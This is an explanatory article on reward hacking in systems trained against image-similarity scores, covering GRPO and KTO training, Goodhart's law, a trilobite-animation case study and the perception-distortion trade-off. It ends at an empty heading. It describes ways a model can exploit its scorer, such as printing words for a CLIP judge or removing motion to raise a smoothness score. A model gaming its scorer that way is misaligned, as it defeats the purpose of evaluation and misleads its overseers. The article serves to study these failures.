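# Reward Hacking When a Language Model Is Optimised Against Image-Similarity Scores

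## What does it mean to train a language model on image-similarity scores?

A language model produces text one small piece (a token) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over what could come next. Other programs can turn this text into pictures. An image generator does so from a written description, and a web browser does so from drawing code. To train the model on image-similarity scores, a second program compares the resulting pictures with real or desired ones and returns a score, and training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. Nobody has to look at the pictures during training, which keeps costs down but also means that nobody notices at once if the score rises for some reason other than better pictures.

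### The loop and its three set-ups

Each round of training has four steps. The language model receives a request and writes several candidate texts. A generator (a model that turns a prompt into images or video) or a renderer (an ordinary program that executes drawing code) makes a picture from each text. A scoring program rates the pictures. Training then raises the probability of the texts that scored well and lowers the probability of the others.

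Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, trained a model this way on SVG, a text format that describes a picture as shapes, paths and colours. In each of 500 training steps, the model wrote 64 programs for each of 32 target images, which makes 2,048 scored attempts per step. They needed this much trial and error because of how language models produce text. Neural networks normally learn by using calculus to compute how a small change in each internal weight would change the error. But a language model picks discrete tokens, which cannot be varied slightly, so that calculation cannot run from the picture back to the model, and the score can only be used to measure how good a finished attempt was.

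The loop comes in three versions, which differ in what training is able to change.

A *prompt writer* is a language model that writes instructions for a generator. Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to rewrite users' requests for the image generator Stable Diffusion. Given a request for a rabbit in a space suit, the trained model kept the sentence and added "digital Art", an illustrator's name and a reference to an art website. The reward was the sum of an aesthetic score and a relevance score, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Once the images matched the original request to a set level, higher relevance earned no more reward, but a higher aesthetic score still did. On one collection of real users' requests, the average aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26 while relevance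 fell from 0.28 to 0.26. Wu, Huang and Yu (2024), in *Animating the Past*, used the same arrangement for video, with a language model that writes prompts for animations of trilobites, which are extinct marine arthropods.

A language model that writes prompts controls only the words, so it can reach only pictures that the image generator would make from some prompt. The same prompt also gives different pictures on different random draws, so Hao and colleagues averaged the reward over three images per prompt.

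A model that writes *drawing code* controls the picture much more precisely, since it sets the position, size and colour of each shape and the renderer adds little that the code does not specify. Typical tasks are to reproduce an icon, a chart or a web page from an image of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for a program $y$ and a target image $x$ as $S(\mathcal{R}(y), x)$, where $\mathcal{R}(y)$ is the rendered picture and $S$ is some measure of similarity. Code can also fail to run, so designers often add a check for that. In *WebVibe* (2026), a system that writes interactive web pages, a page scores zero if it does not render. Otherwise, half its reward comes from working buttons and links and half from visual similarity, which is scored by a *fixed judge*, a model that stays unchanged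 during training.

In the remaining version, the *generator itself* learns from the score, and no language model is trained. For video, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, describe generation as drawing a clip $\mathbf{v}$ from a distribution $p_\theta(\mathbf{v} \mid \mathbf{c})$, where $\mathbf{c}$ is the prompt and $\theta$ the generator's weights. Direct training changes $\theta$, and with it what every prompt produces, while a prompt writer changes only $\mathbf{c}$. Evidence from direct training may therefore not apply to prompt writers. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list blank images and motionless clips among the results of training generators too hard on a score. A prompt writer could get these results only if some prompt already makes the unchanged generator produce them. Such a prompt may exist, but that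 is a separate question about the generator.

### How a program measures similarity

The simplest measure is pixel error: subtract one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and average the squared differences. Rodriguez and colleagues first rescaled both images to the same average brightness and contrast, so that a mere change of exposure would not count. With $N$ pixel values their reward is

$$R = \operatorname{clip}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\lVert I_{\text{in}} - I_{\text{pred}} \rVert^2,\ -1,\ 1\right),$$

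which works out to twice the correlation between the two images' pixels, minus one, and never less than −1. Pixel error is exact but brittle. Shift a finely patterned picture sideways by a few pixels and the error can be large, though a person would call the two pictures the same.

Keypoint matching ignores most of the image. A detector such as ORB, which Wu and colleagues used, finds distinctive spots like corners and describes the surroundings of each with a short string of binary digits. The matching program then pairs spots from the two images whose strings differ in the fewest digits. Many close pairs mean that the images share local detail, but their overall shapes may still differ.

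Most other measures pass both images through a neural network and compare their features, the long list of numbers the network computes internally for each image. The difference between the two lists is called a *feature distance*. A common choice of network is Inception-v3, which was trained to sort photographs into categories.

Inception features are also the raw material of the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which is something different from a distance between two images. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it to compare a whole *set* of generated images with a whole set of real ones. They computed the features of every image in each set, summarised each set by its mean and covariance (how the features vary, and vary together), and measured the distance between the two summaries:

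$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those for the real ones, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each estimate. If each set contains only one image, there is no variation, so the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to the squared distance between the two images' features. Wu and colleagues compute this quantity between neighbouring video frames and call it FID, which is misleading because it lacks the part of FID that registers a lack of variety.

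Even genuine FID does not grade individual pictures. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, gave Stable Diffusion more steps per image and found that a learned score of individual image quality improved while FID on a standard photograph collection got worse. They traced two thirds of the worsening to a single direction in feature space, along which the extra steps moved the generated pictures toward simple compositions with one subject and away from the cluttered photographs.

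LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is also a feature distance, but it compares two images location by location and at several depths of the network, with weights that its designers fitted to human judgements of which pictures look alike. A lower score again means the images are closer.

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which OpenAI trained together to give a picture and its caption similar features. It can therefore score a picture against a sentence, as in the relevance score of Hao and colleagues, or against another picture, as in *VisRefiner* (2026), which compares rendered web pages with a target screenshot. DINO networks learn features from images without captions or labels, and DINO similarity compares two pictures using those features. *Visual-ERM* (2026), which proposes a new judge of drawing code, says that similarity of this sort is often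 coarse-grained and hard to interpret.

### How a score changes the model

*Best-of-n selection* involves no training. The model writes $n$ texts, the scorer rates the $n$ resulting pictures, and the user keeps the top one. This still optimises for the score, and more strongly as $n$ grows. Fine-tuning the model on its own top-scoring texts and repeating the process turns selection into training. This method is called RAFT, and Kaduri and colleagues used it as a baseline.

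*Preference optimisation* converts scores into an order. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a better and a worse text for the same request and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. A variant, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), uses texts labelled desirable or undesirable. Both methods discard the size of the score difference, so a picture that scores slightly higher than another can count as much as one that scores much higher.

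*Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is the method behind most of the drawing-code systems above. The model writes a group of texts for one request, and each text's reward $R_i$ counts only in comparison with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the group's mean and standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Texts with positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less so, usually with a penalty on drift from the starting model. Take four pictures with scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73. Their values of $A_i$ are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Four pictures with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get practically the same values, although the differences between them are ten times as large. Wang and colleagues point to this normalisation as one cause of trouble in image generators,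 since it can magnify differences that mean nothing. (Rodriguez and colleagues subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation, which avoids this particular effect.)

### Proxy scores, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

All the measures above are *proxy scores*, automatically computed numbers used during training in place of the quality people want. Wang and colleagues write the wanted quality as $r^\star$ and the proxy as $\tilde r$, and call the difference between them the proxy gap. For example, *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a system that writes code for charts, uses a rule-based score that checks chart type, layout, text and colour, but a chart with overlapping labels can still get full marks.

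That chart shows a flaw in the score, which leads to *reward hacking* only if optimisation exploits it. Reward hacking means that the proxy score rises while the intended quality stays the same or falls. Wang and colleagues use the term only for cases where quality falls. The wider sense suits image scoring better, because a prompt writer that gains points without visible improvement has defeated the purpose of the score. In either sense, showing reward hacking requires measuring both the proxy and something closer to what people want.

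A measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure, a pattern known as *Goodhart's law*. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), the name comes from a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

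Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form. Suppose that the score equals true quality plus random error. Picking the highest-scoring picture out of a hundred then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error, such as a pose that happens to line up with a reference photograph. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves with equal variance, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean score is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this affects every inexact measure. But the winner's expected quality is still above average, so this mechanism alone inflates scores without making pictures worse.

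In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes into a region where the score no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure. Among ordinary renderings of an animal, those with more surface detail may well be more realistic, so a score that rewards detail works. Far beyond that range, added detail becomes noise but still raises the score. The artificial textures and high-frequency grid patterns that Wang and colleagues report from image generators would fit this description.

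Causal Goodhart is the error of treating a correlate of quality as a cause of it. Suppose that the real photographs of a fossil all come from museums and have a plain grey backdrop. Among existing images, the backdrop is then a fair sign of a genuine specimen. If a prompt writer adds "plain grey backdrop", the similarity score rises but the anatomy does not change. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a text example: if long answers tend to be good only because informative answers run long, selecting for length produces longer answers that are not necessarily more informative.

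Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that has its own goals and acts with the measure in mind. In image scoring, this would be a language model that has some internal representation of its judge and has the words "trilobite fossil" printed across the image because a CLIP-based judge rewards printed words. Blind trial and error could produce the same caption, and one could not tell from the image alone which had happened. The 2022 work on scaling laws set this mechanism aside on the grounds that its models were too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

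## How did one system score the realism and smoothness of animated trilobites?

Trilobites left only fossils, so any film of a walking trilobite is a reconstruction. Wu and colleagues wanted to make such films from text for research and teaching, but found that existing video generators had trouble with visual realism and consistency from frame to frame. With no footage of the living animal to imitate, they trained a prompt writer on two automatic scores, one for each problem.

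### The script and the fossils

The prompt writer, called the Script Writer, turns a scene into a list of short instructions, each with a frame number. In one script, a trilobite kicks up sand at frame 5, and instructions at frames 25, 45, 65 and 85 describe what the sand does next. A script gives the language model more control than a single caption would, because the model can decide when things happen and how many instructions to write for each stretch of the clip.

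Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the video generator by continuing its training on a small, specialised collection of 9,088 photographs of fossils of one species, *Eoredlichia intermedia*. This was worth doing because, in their comparisons, the commercial tool Pika drew animals unlike any known trilobite, and AnimateDiff, a published method for animation from text, drew a round one.

They then used the same photographs as the reference set for the realism score. They justify relying on one species by saying that it represents the visual details of trilobites in general, which seems doubtful. The American Museum of Natural History's short film *The Most Successful Animals You've Never Seen* puts the number of named species above 22,000, some spiny, some flat, some with many segments and some with few. A careful animation of a spiny species could therefore score worse than a mediocre one of *Eoredlichia*.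 This objection doesn't apply to videos of *Eoredlichia*, but fine-tuning also trained the generator to imitate the same photographs that the scoring program uses for comparison. A frame that copies one of them, including the cracks in the rock, could score as well as a newly drawn animal with the same anatomy, or better.

### The smoothness score

Call the frames of a video $f_1, \dots, f_T$ and write $\phi(f)$ for the Inception features of a frame. The smoothness score is

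$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert \phi(f_t) - \phi(f_{t+1}) \rVert^2 .$$

Because the score squares the length of each step, it penalises flicker and sudden jumps more than gradual change, as it should. If the features have to travel a distance of 10 over the whole clip, a single jump loses 100 points, while ten steps of length 1 lose only 10 in total. But the score also rises when less changes. Ten steps of length ½ lose only 2.5 points, and a clip in which nothing changes gets the maximum score of zero. A prompt writer can therefore raise the score either by making a change more gradual or by removing it.

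Each term of the sum is the two-frame distance, without a covariance term, that Wu and colleagues call FID. The name makes the score seem better validated than it is. Heusel and colleagues found that FID followed the level of noise in images more consistently than an older measure, the Inception Score, but their result was for sets of images and does not carry over to pairs of neighbouring frames.

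### The realism score

For a reference set $X$ and a distance $D$ between two images, the realism score is

$$R = -\max_{t}\ \min_{x \in X} D(f_t, x).$$

For each frame, the program computes the distance to every fossil photograph and keeps the smallest (the closest-reference rule). It then takes the largest of these values over all frames (the worst-frame rule) and negates it to get the score. If a video's three frames are at distances of 20, 25 and 60 from their nearest photographs, the score is −60, and improving only the first two frames would not change it.

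Both rules are sensible. A frame shows the animal in one pose from one angle, so an average over all the photographs would penalise it for not also resembling fossils in other positions. The worst-frame rule is useful because a trilobite that dissolves for a moment can spoil the video for a viewer, and an average over frames could hide that moment. The drawback of combining the rules is that the pairing of one frame with one photograph sets the score for the whole video.

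The distance $D$ comes from the keypoint method ORB, which Rublee, Rabaud and colleagues (2011) proposed in *ORB* as an alternative that takes less computation than two established methods. *ORB (Oriented FAST and Rotated BRIEF)*, a tutorial for the widely used image-processing library OpenCV, describes it as basically a fusion of two older tools, with modifications. FAST finds corner-like pixels, where a long arc of the surrounding pixels is clearly lighter or darker than the centre. BRIEF describes the patch around each such pixel by a fixed series of yes-or-no tests of whether one point is brighter than another. The answers form the patch's binary string, usually 256 digits long. ORB rotates the pattern of comparisons to match the patch's orientation, so a tilted trilobite still gets roughly the same strings as an upright one.

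The number of differing digits, by which the program pairs the strings, is called the Hamming distance. For 10110 and 10011 it is 2. Since the comparisons use only brightness, colour has no effect except through brightness. (This may even be an advantage here, because a fossil has the colour of its rock and not of the living animal.)

The matching step produces a list of matched pairs, each with its own Hamming distance, but the formula needs a single number $D$. Wu and colleagues do not say how they compute $D$ from the list, so anyone who tries to reproduce the system has to guess, and each guess would allow a different exploit. If $D$ is the average distance of the ten best pairs, one small patch of convincing shell may be enough for a good score. If $D$ instead falls as the number of close pairs grows, frames with many corners, such as those showing gravel, have an advantage.

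Whatever $D$ is, the realism score does not measure movement. It is calculated for each frame separately, so shuffling a video's frames would not change $R$. The fossil photographs could not supply this information, since a still picture does not record a gait. Shuffling would lower the smoothness score, but that score cannot distinguish a plausible walk from a stiff-legged slide across the sea floor. The lack of any test for plausible movement is a serious gap in a project that aims to reconstruct behaviour.

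### From scores to training labels

Wu and colleagues used the scores $S$ and $R$ only to rank prompts, then trained the prompt writer on the ranking with KTO, the label-based method from the previous section.

One advantage of this arrangement is that it saves computation. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the method, describes ordinary reinforcement learning from feedback as slow, largely because the model has to keep producing fresh outputs during training, and as often unstable. In the trilobite system, each fresh output also requires a fresh video, and scoring a video of 100 frames against 9,088 photographs takes about 900,000 image comparisons. With KTO, one can score a batch of scripts once and then train on the stored labels. Another advantage is that a ranking doesn't require assumptions about what a given difference in score means. The scores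 have no natural units, so nobody knows how much realism a difference of 5 in $R$ represents, or how it compares with a difference of 5 in $S$.

KTO works as follows. Take a scene $x$ and a script $y$, and let $r$ be the logarithm of how much more likely the model has become to write $y$ than it was before training. Let $z_0$ be the model's overall drift from its starting point, measured on the same scale. Training then tries to increase

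$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable,} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,} \end{cases}$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, $\beta$ controls how quickly the benefit levels off, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights of the two kinds of example. Neither $S$ nor $R$ appears in this formula. Their only role is to decide which of the two lines applies.

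A ranking still has to be converted into labels. In their experiments with text, Ethayarajh and colleagues labelled the preferred output of each pair desirable and the other undesirable, and admitted that this was a naive assumption. If two scripts both produce bad trilobite videos, the less bad one is still labelled desirable. For numerical scores, they suggest setting a threshold and giving more weight to extreme values. This would avoid the problem, provided that the threshold reflects the quality of the videos.

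None of this protects against an exploit. Suppose an honest script gets a realism score of −50 and a script that uses a trick gets −30. The second script ranks higher and becomes the example to imitate, just as it would with a score of −49. Ranking prevents a single extremely high score from dominating training, but training still favours the script with the higher score.

KTO's tolerance for bad data may help with random mistakes, but not with a consistent bias in the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, under a mild technical condition, an example has almost no effect once $r$ lies very far from $z_0$. They argue that KTO may therefore ignore many mislabelled examples, since a wrong label often looks like something the model finds very hard to learn. But if calm water reliably scores well, scripts with calm water will win in scene after scene, and the model can easily learn that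 pattern.

The trick can be reinforced without working every time. The generator involves chance, so the same script can win on one draw and lose on the next, which produces contradictory labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues show that in a two-output case with such labels, KTO with equal weights shifts probability towards whichever output wins more often. This is the right behaviour when the contradictions are ordinary noise, but it also means that a trick that wins six times out of ten would become more probable.

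### What improved, and by which measure

The evidence for greater realism from prompt training consists of two before-and-after examples. In a scene with a volcanic eruption, the original prompt described trilobites in general terms, and the animal in the selected frame blended into the background. The optimised prompt mentioned a hard shell, and the frame's match score with its closest photograph rose from 0.07 to 0.35. In a scene with *Anomalocaris*, a large Cambrian predator, the new prompt added the body's lengthwise lobes and details of texture, and the score rose from 0.158 to 0.33. These scores may be the share of keypoints that were matched. They cannot be values of $R$, which is minus a distance and so is never positive.

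Wu and colleagues picked out these frames and compared them with the same fossil photographs used in training, so the scores would have risen whether the prompt writer had learned to request better anatomy or had only found words that produce more matches. Wu and colleagues also report that the shell became clearer and the animal easier to see, which is stronger evidence of improvement. If these two examples are typical, the prompts did improve something that viewers care about, but two are too few to establish that.

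The user study does not depend on the automatic scores, which makes it the best evidence in the paper that the videos look good. Participants rated videos from four systems on a scale from 1 to 4:

| System | Smoothness | Visual realism | Consistency with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Gen-3 (Runway) | 3.02 | 2.22 | 2.41 |
| Pika | 2.47 | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| AnimateDiff | 1.27 | 1.41 | 1.44 |

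Wu and colleagues call this scale equivalent to an average ranking. The four realism averages fit that description, since they add up to 10.00, the same total as ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A realism rating of 3.70 therefore seems to mean that people usually put this system first, which they could do even if all four systems looked rather unconvincing.

Wu and colleagues do not give the number of participants. This may not matter much for realism, because the lead is so large. The lead over Gen-3 in smoothness is smaller. Given the variances in the paper, and treating the ratings as independent, that lead would need about a dozen raters to reach twice its standard error.

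The larger problem is that the study compares whole systems. The winning system's generator was fine-tuned on thousands of trilobite fossils, and there is no sign that the commercial tools had similar training. This difference alone might explain the result. Measuring the effect of training the prompt writer would require ratings of videos made by the same fine-tuned generator with the old and new prompts, which the study does not include.

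For smoothness, the paper does compare results before and after prompt training. A graph shows the distance between neighbouring frames in one video sequence of about 100 frames. Before training, there are peaks near frame 15 and between frames 60 and 80, where the picture changed abruptly. After training, the peaks are fewer and lower. But the smoothness score was based on this same distance, so the graph is good evidence that training raised the score, at least in this sequence, and weak evidence that the animal moves better.

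In one scene, a trilobite glides among plants, and the original script had a single instruction at frame 70. The trained model added instructions at frames 71, 72 and 74, the last of which has the animal keep a "steady pace". Wu and colleagues report that the antennae moved jerkily before and fluidly afterwards. The closely spaced instructions plausibly helped the generator draw the same glide with less flicker, which would be a real improvement.

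The sand scene is harder to judge. In the original script, the cloud thickened unevenly and hid the trilobite for a moment. In the optimised script, it keeps a "consistent density" and covers only part of the animal. Both changes should raise the smoothness score, and the second probably raises the realism score too, because a frame where sand hides the trilobite has little to match with a fossil. But sand kicked up from the sea floor does not normally spread at a consistent density. The new clip may be more pleasant to watch, but it shows a different and easier event, so we cannot tell from the comparison whether the system got better at animating a trilobite in a sandstorm or learned to avoid that scene.

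## Why is a high similarity score not proof of realism?

Wu and colleagues measured realism by comparing frames with photographs, assuming that a picture close to a real one will also look real. Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this assumption, common among designers of image measures, can be wrong. They distinguish *distortion*, the difference between a picture and a particular original, from *perceptual quality*, how much a picture looks like a natural image, whether or not it resembles that original.

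An image can do well on similarity and badly on realism, or the reverse. A photograph of a mountain is perfectly realistic but a terrible match for a photograph of a hand. Painting a sixth finger into a copy of the hand photograph changes only a small share of its pixels, so the copy would score as similar on most measures, even though real photographs of six-fingered hands are very rare.

### The perception-distortion trade-off

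Blau and Michaeli studied image restoration, where an algorithm estimates an original picture from a damaged copy. Usually several originals could have led to the same damaged copy, and this uncertainty causes the conflict between similarity and realism.

Suppose a blurred photograph of an insect shows that a leg occupies one of two neighbouring pixels, each equally likely. The two sharp candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1), where 1 means dark. An algorithm that always draws the leg on the left has a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, so 1 on average. An algorithm that draws the average of the candidates, (½, ½), always has a squared error of ¼ + ¼ = ½. This is the lowest possible expected error, but the picture shows two half-transparent legs and looks like neither candidate.

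The algorithm could instead toss a coin and draw one sharp leg. Its expected error is then 1 again, but its pictures as a group look exactly like the originals. (Always drawing the left leg has the same error and gives sharp pictures too, but someone who saw a hundred of them would notice that the leg is never on the right.)

Suppose the algorithm tosses the coin with probability $q$ and draws the average otherwise. Its expected error is $D = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{q}{2}$. Blau and Michaeli measure realism by how often an ideal observer could tell the outputs from real images. Given equal numbers of real and generated images, this observer always recognises the half-transparent legs and can only guess about the sharp ones, so the success rate is $1 - \tfrac{q}{2} = \tfrac32 - D$. As the error rises from its minimum of $\tfrac12$ to 1, the observer's success rate falls from 100% to 50%, which is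 no better than chance.

In general, they define

$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat X \mid Y}} d(p_X, p_{\hat X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X, \hat X)] \le D,$$

where $X$ is the original, $Y$ the damaged picture, $\hat X$ the algorithm's output, $\Delta$ the distortion measure, and $d$ the gap between the distribution of outputs and that of natural images. $P(D)$ is thus the best realism available to an algorithm whose average distortion is at most $D$. It can never get worse as $D$ grows, since a looser limit keeps every algorithm that met the stricter one and admits others.

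Blau and Michaeli prove that no distortion measure guarantees realistic pictures when it is minimised. If only one algorithm minimises the distortion, its outputs may match natural images in one setting, but an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of images can make them stop matching. If several algorithms minimise it, at least one has unrealistic outputs. This holds for feature distances as well as pixel error.

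Blur is only one possible symptom, as Blau and Michaeli showed in an experiment with noisy handwritten digits. Their collection contained 54,000 digit images and 5,400 blank ones. Minimising squared error produced blurry digits. They also tried an all-or-nothing measure, which treats every output except the exact original as equally wrong, so the best strategy is to pick the single most probable original. This prevents averaging, and every output was a valid image. But as the noise increased, more and more of the outputs were blank, because the blank image was more common than any particular digit image.

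"The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff" compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs, using an automatic estimate of perceptual quality. Among the algorithms closest to the limit on combining low distortion with high perceptual quality, those with lower distortion had worse perceptual quality. Further from the limit, the two could improve together. A similarity score may therefore be a good guide early in training and a bad one later, as in extremal Goodhart.

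The theorem applies only when the damage is irreversible. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) explains that the conflict disappears if the available information allows a perfect reproduction of the input. The theorem also concerns averages over many images, so it doesn't establish anything about a single picture. The extra distortion needed for realism may also be modest. For squared error, perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum distortion, as in the insect example.

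The trilobite system falls outside these conditions because there is no hidden original for each frame. The closest-reference rule removes the reason to blur when the reference set includes the right pose, but it can reward blur when that pose is missing. If both sharp insects are in the reference set, each has a squared distance of 0 from its nearest reference, while their average has a squared distance of ½. Now suppose there are three possible leg positions and the reference set includes only the outer two, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A real insect with its leg in the middle, (0, 1, 0), is at a squared distance of 2 from both references. The blurred average, (½, 0, ½), is at a squared distance of ½ and gets the better score. A project that animates an extinct animal needs many poses that nobody has photographed.

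### What would a measure of realism have to do?

Similarity does not measure realism, and Theis (2024) argues in *What makes an image realistic?* that a picture's probability under a good statistical model of real images does not either. He treats a picture as realistic if it is a plausible sample from some distribution $P$, such as the distribution of natural photographs, and uses coin tosses to show that a plausible sample is not the same as a probable one.

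Maximising probability can lead away from realism. If a coin lands heads very slightly more often than tails, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw that sequence would suspect that something was wrong. Similarly, models of natural images generally give a high probability to a completely flat picture.

A second idea is to require a typical probability, neither too high nor too low. With a fair coin, however, every sequence of the same length has the same probability, so 1,000 heads passes this test as well. Counting the heads would catch that sequence but not one that strictly alternates. Adding more tests does not solve the problem, because any sequence would fail a test designed to pick out exactly that sequence.

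Theis's answer is to ask whether there is a simpler explanation for the picture than that it came from $P$. He measures a lack of realism by

$$U(x) = -\log P(x) - K(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 bits whatever the sequence. A program that prints 1,000 heads is very short, so $U$ is large. An ordinary irregular sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so $U$ is near zero. A flat picture fails for the same reason as the run of heads.

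Nobody can use this formula directly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. Theis cites work that approximated $K$ with the size of an image's compressed file, which greatly improved the detection of images from the wrong source. But he leaves open whether such an approximation would still work if a model were optimised against it. That is harder than detection because the measure has to handle any unrealistic image that training might come across. His proposal is also not the standard view. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) still describes perceptual quality as a gap between two distributions, which takes many images to estimate. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) adopts his approach to judging individual outputs, but its ideal critic is also impossible to compute.

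Theis's definition also makes clear that realism is relative. A handwritten digit is realistic as a digit and unrealistic as a natural photograph. The 9,088 images in the trilobite reference set are samples of fossil photographs, and a perfect film of a living trilobite would be a very unlikely sample from that distribution. Even an ideal measure of realism, applied to this reference set, would answer the wrong question. (It would also accept an exact copy of a reference photograph, as would a person who saw only that picture.)

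### What image encoders learn to ignore

Pixel error is oversensitive to small shifts, and this is a common reason for switching to features from a network such as DINO or CLIP. Training teaches these networks to give similar features to pictures with similar content, even if the position or scale changes. This property, called *invariance*, is just what recognition needs, since a trilobite is a trilobite wherever it lies in the frame. But if a network $\phi$ gives a picture $x$ and its shifted version $Tx$ the same features, then

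$$\lVert \phi(Tx) - \phi(x) \rVert = 0,$$

and the score cannot register the shift even if the shift is the mistake.

Complete invariance is rare, but partial invariance can hide large errors. *A Novel Image Similarity Metric for Scene Composition Structure* (2025) gives an example in which CLIP similarity stayed high after an image was rotated 90 degrees. LPIPS had the opposite fault as a measure of composition, because it penalised noise and blur that left the arrangement intact. ORB, the method behind the trilobite realism score, compensates for rotation by design, so a trilobite that rolls onto its side while walking may match the fossils about as well as before.

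A bubble drawn slightly too low on a chart represents a different number. *Visual-ERM* describes a redrawn chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 to the original, although the colour bar, the y-axis and the position of a bubble were wrong. The paper's own judge, a model trained to list the differences between two images, found these errors.

The researchers behind *Visual-ERM* also trained a model to write chart code with DINO similarity as the reward. The score rose quickly and then levelled off, which they call consistent with reward hacking. A plateau alone is weak evidence, since any score with a maximum has to level off eventually, whether the charts are good or bad. Their separate benchmarks are more informative (higher is better, and the scale differs from task to task):

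| Task | Before training | DINO reward | Visual-ERM reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart to code | 69.6 | 76.1 | 78.0 |
| Table to text | 76.8 | 65.3 | 79.5 |
| Image to SVG | 87.9 | 86.3 | 91.6 |

For charts, the DINO reward produced more than three quarters of the improvement that the specialised judge did, so training helped despite the plateau. For tables, it made the results worse. A table consists mostly of exact text in exact places, and one wrong digit barely changes the overall look of the page. The SVG result is a small loss, but its components fit the explanation from invariance. CLIP similarity, which reflects the general content, rose slightly from 92.5 to 92.7, while LPIPS distance, which depends more on local detail, worsened from 19.2 to 23.3.

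The table result comes close to showing reward hacking, but the published training curve is for charts. It is reasonable to infer that the DINO score also rose for tables, because training maximised it.

### How well do the scores match human ratings?

A similarity measure might still be useful for judging realism if it agreed with people about similarity. Bayramli, Suleymanzade and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens*, as part of CultDiff, a benchmark of landmarks, clothing and food from ten countries. Three people from each country compared a generated picture of, say, a dish with three real photographs of it. They rated the similarity from 1 to 5, both overall and for aspects such as colour or ingredients. Bayramli and colleagues averaged these ratings and compared them with the automatic scores.

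They report Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation with the human ranking was −0.14 for LPIPS and −0.11 for FID. Both measures are distances, which should fall as perceived similarity rises, so perfect agreement would be −1. Both values are instead close to zero, and LPIPS appears to account for less than 2% of the variation in the human ranking (the square of −0.14). SSIM, an older measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, had a correlation of 0.05. Even the measure that Bayramli and colleagues trained on human ratings reached only 0.18.

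These numbers don't directly measure realism, which the participants rated in a separate question. They may also understate agreement on similarity, because individual taste adds noise when there are three raters per country, and because participants compared each generated picture with three photographs at once, while the automatic measures compared pictures in pairs.

Similarity measures do much better on an easier test. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements about which of two synthetic images is more like a third. DINO features matched the human choice 90.2% of the time and various CLIP models between 82% and 87%, where guessing would give 50%. Choosing between two variants of one picture is simpler than placing hundreds of buildings and dishes on a common scale.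 It is also closer to training, which usually compares several attempts at the same request. CultDiff may therefore understate how well similarity rewards work, at least as long as the attempts resemble the images on which the measures do well.

*CLPIPS* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that existing similarity measures agree only moderately with human similarity rankings when people try to recreate an image by prompting. Some tasks also need a check for correctness, which similarity scores don't provide. In *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), a benchmark where models answer reasoning problems by drawing the solution, the DINO, CLIP and LPIPS scores measure how close a drawing is to the right answer, but not whether it is correct. The benchmark's main score therefore comes from a separate judge, with 65% of the weight on correctness.

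### Small changes that move the score

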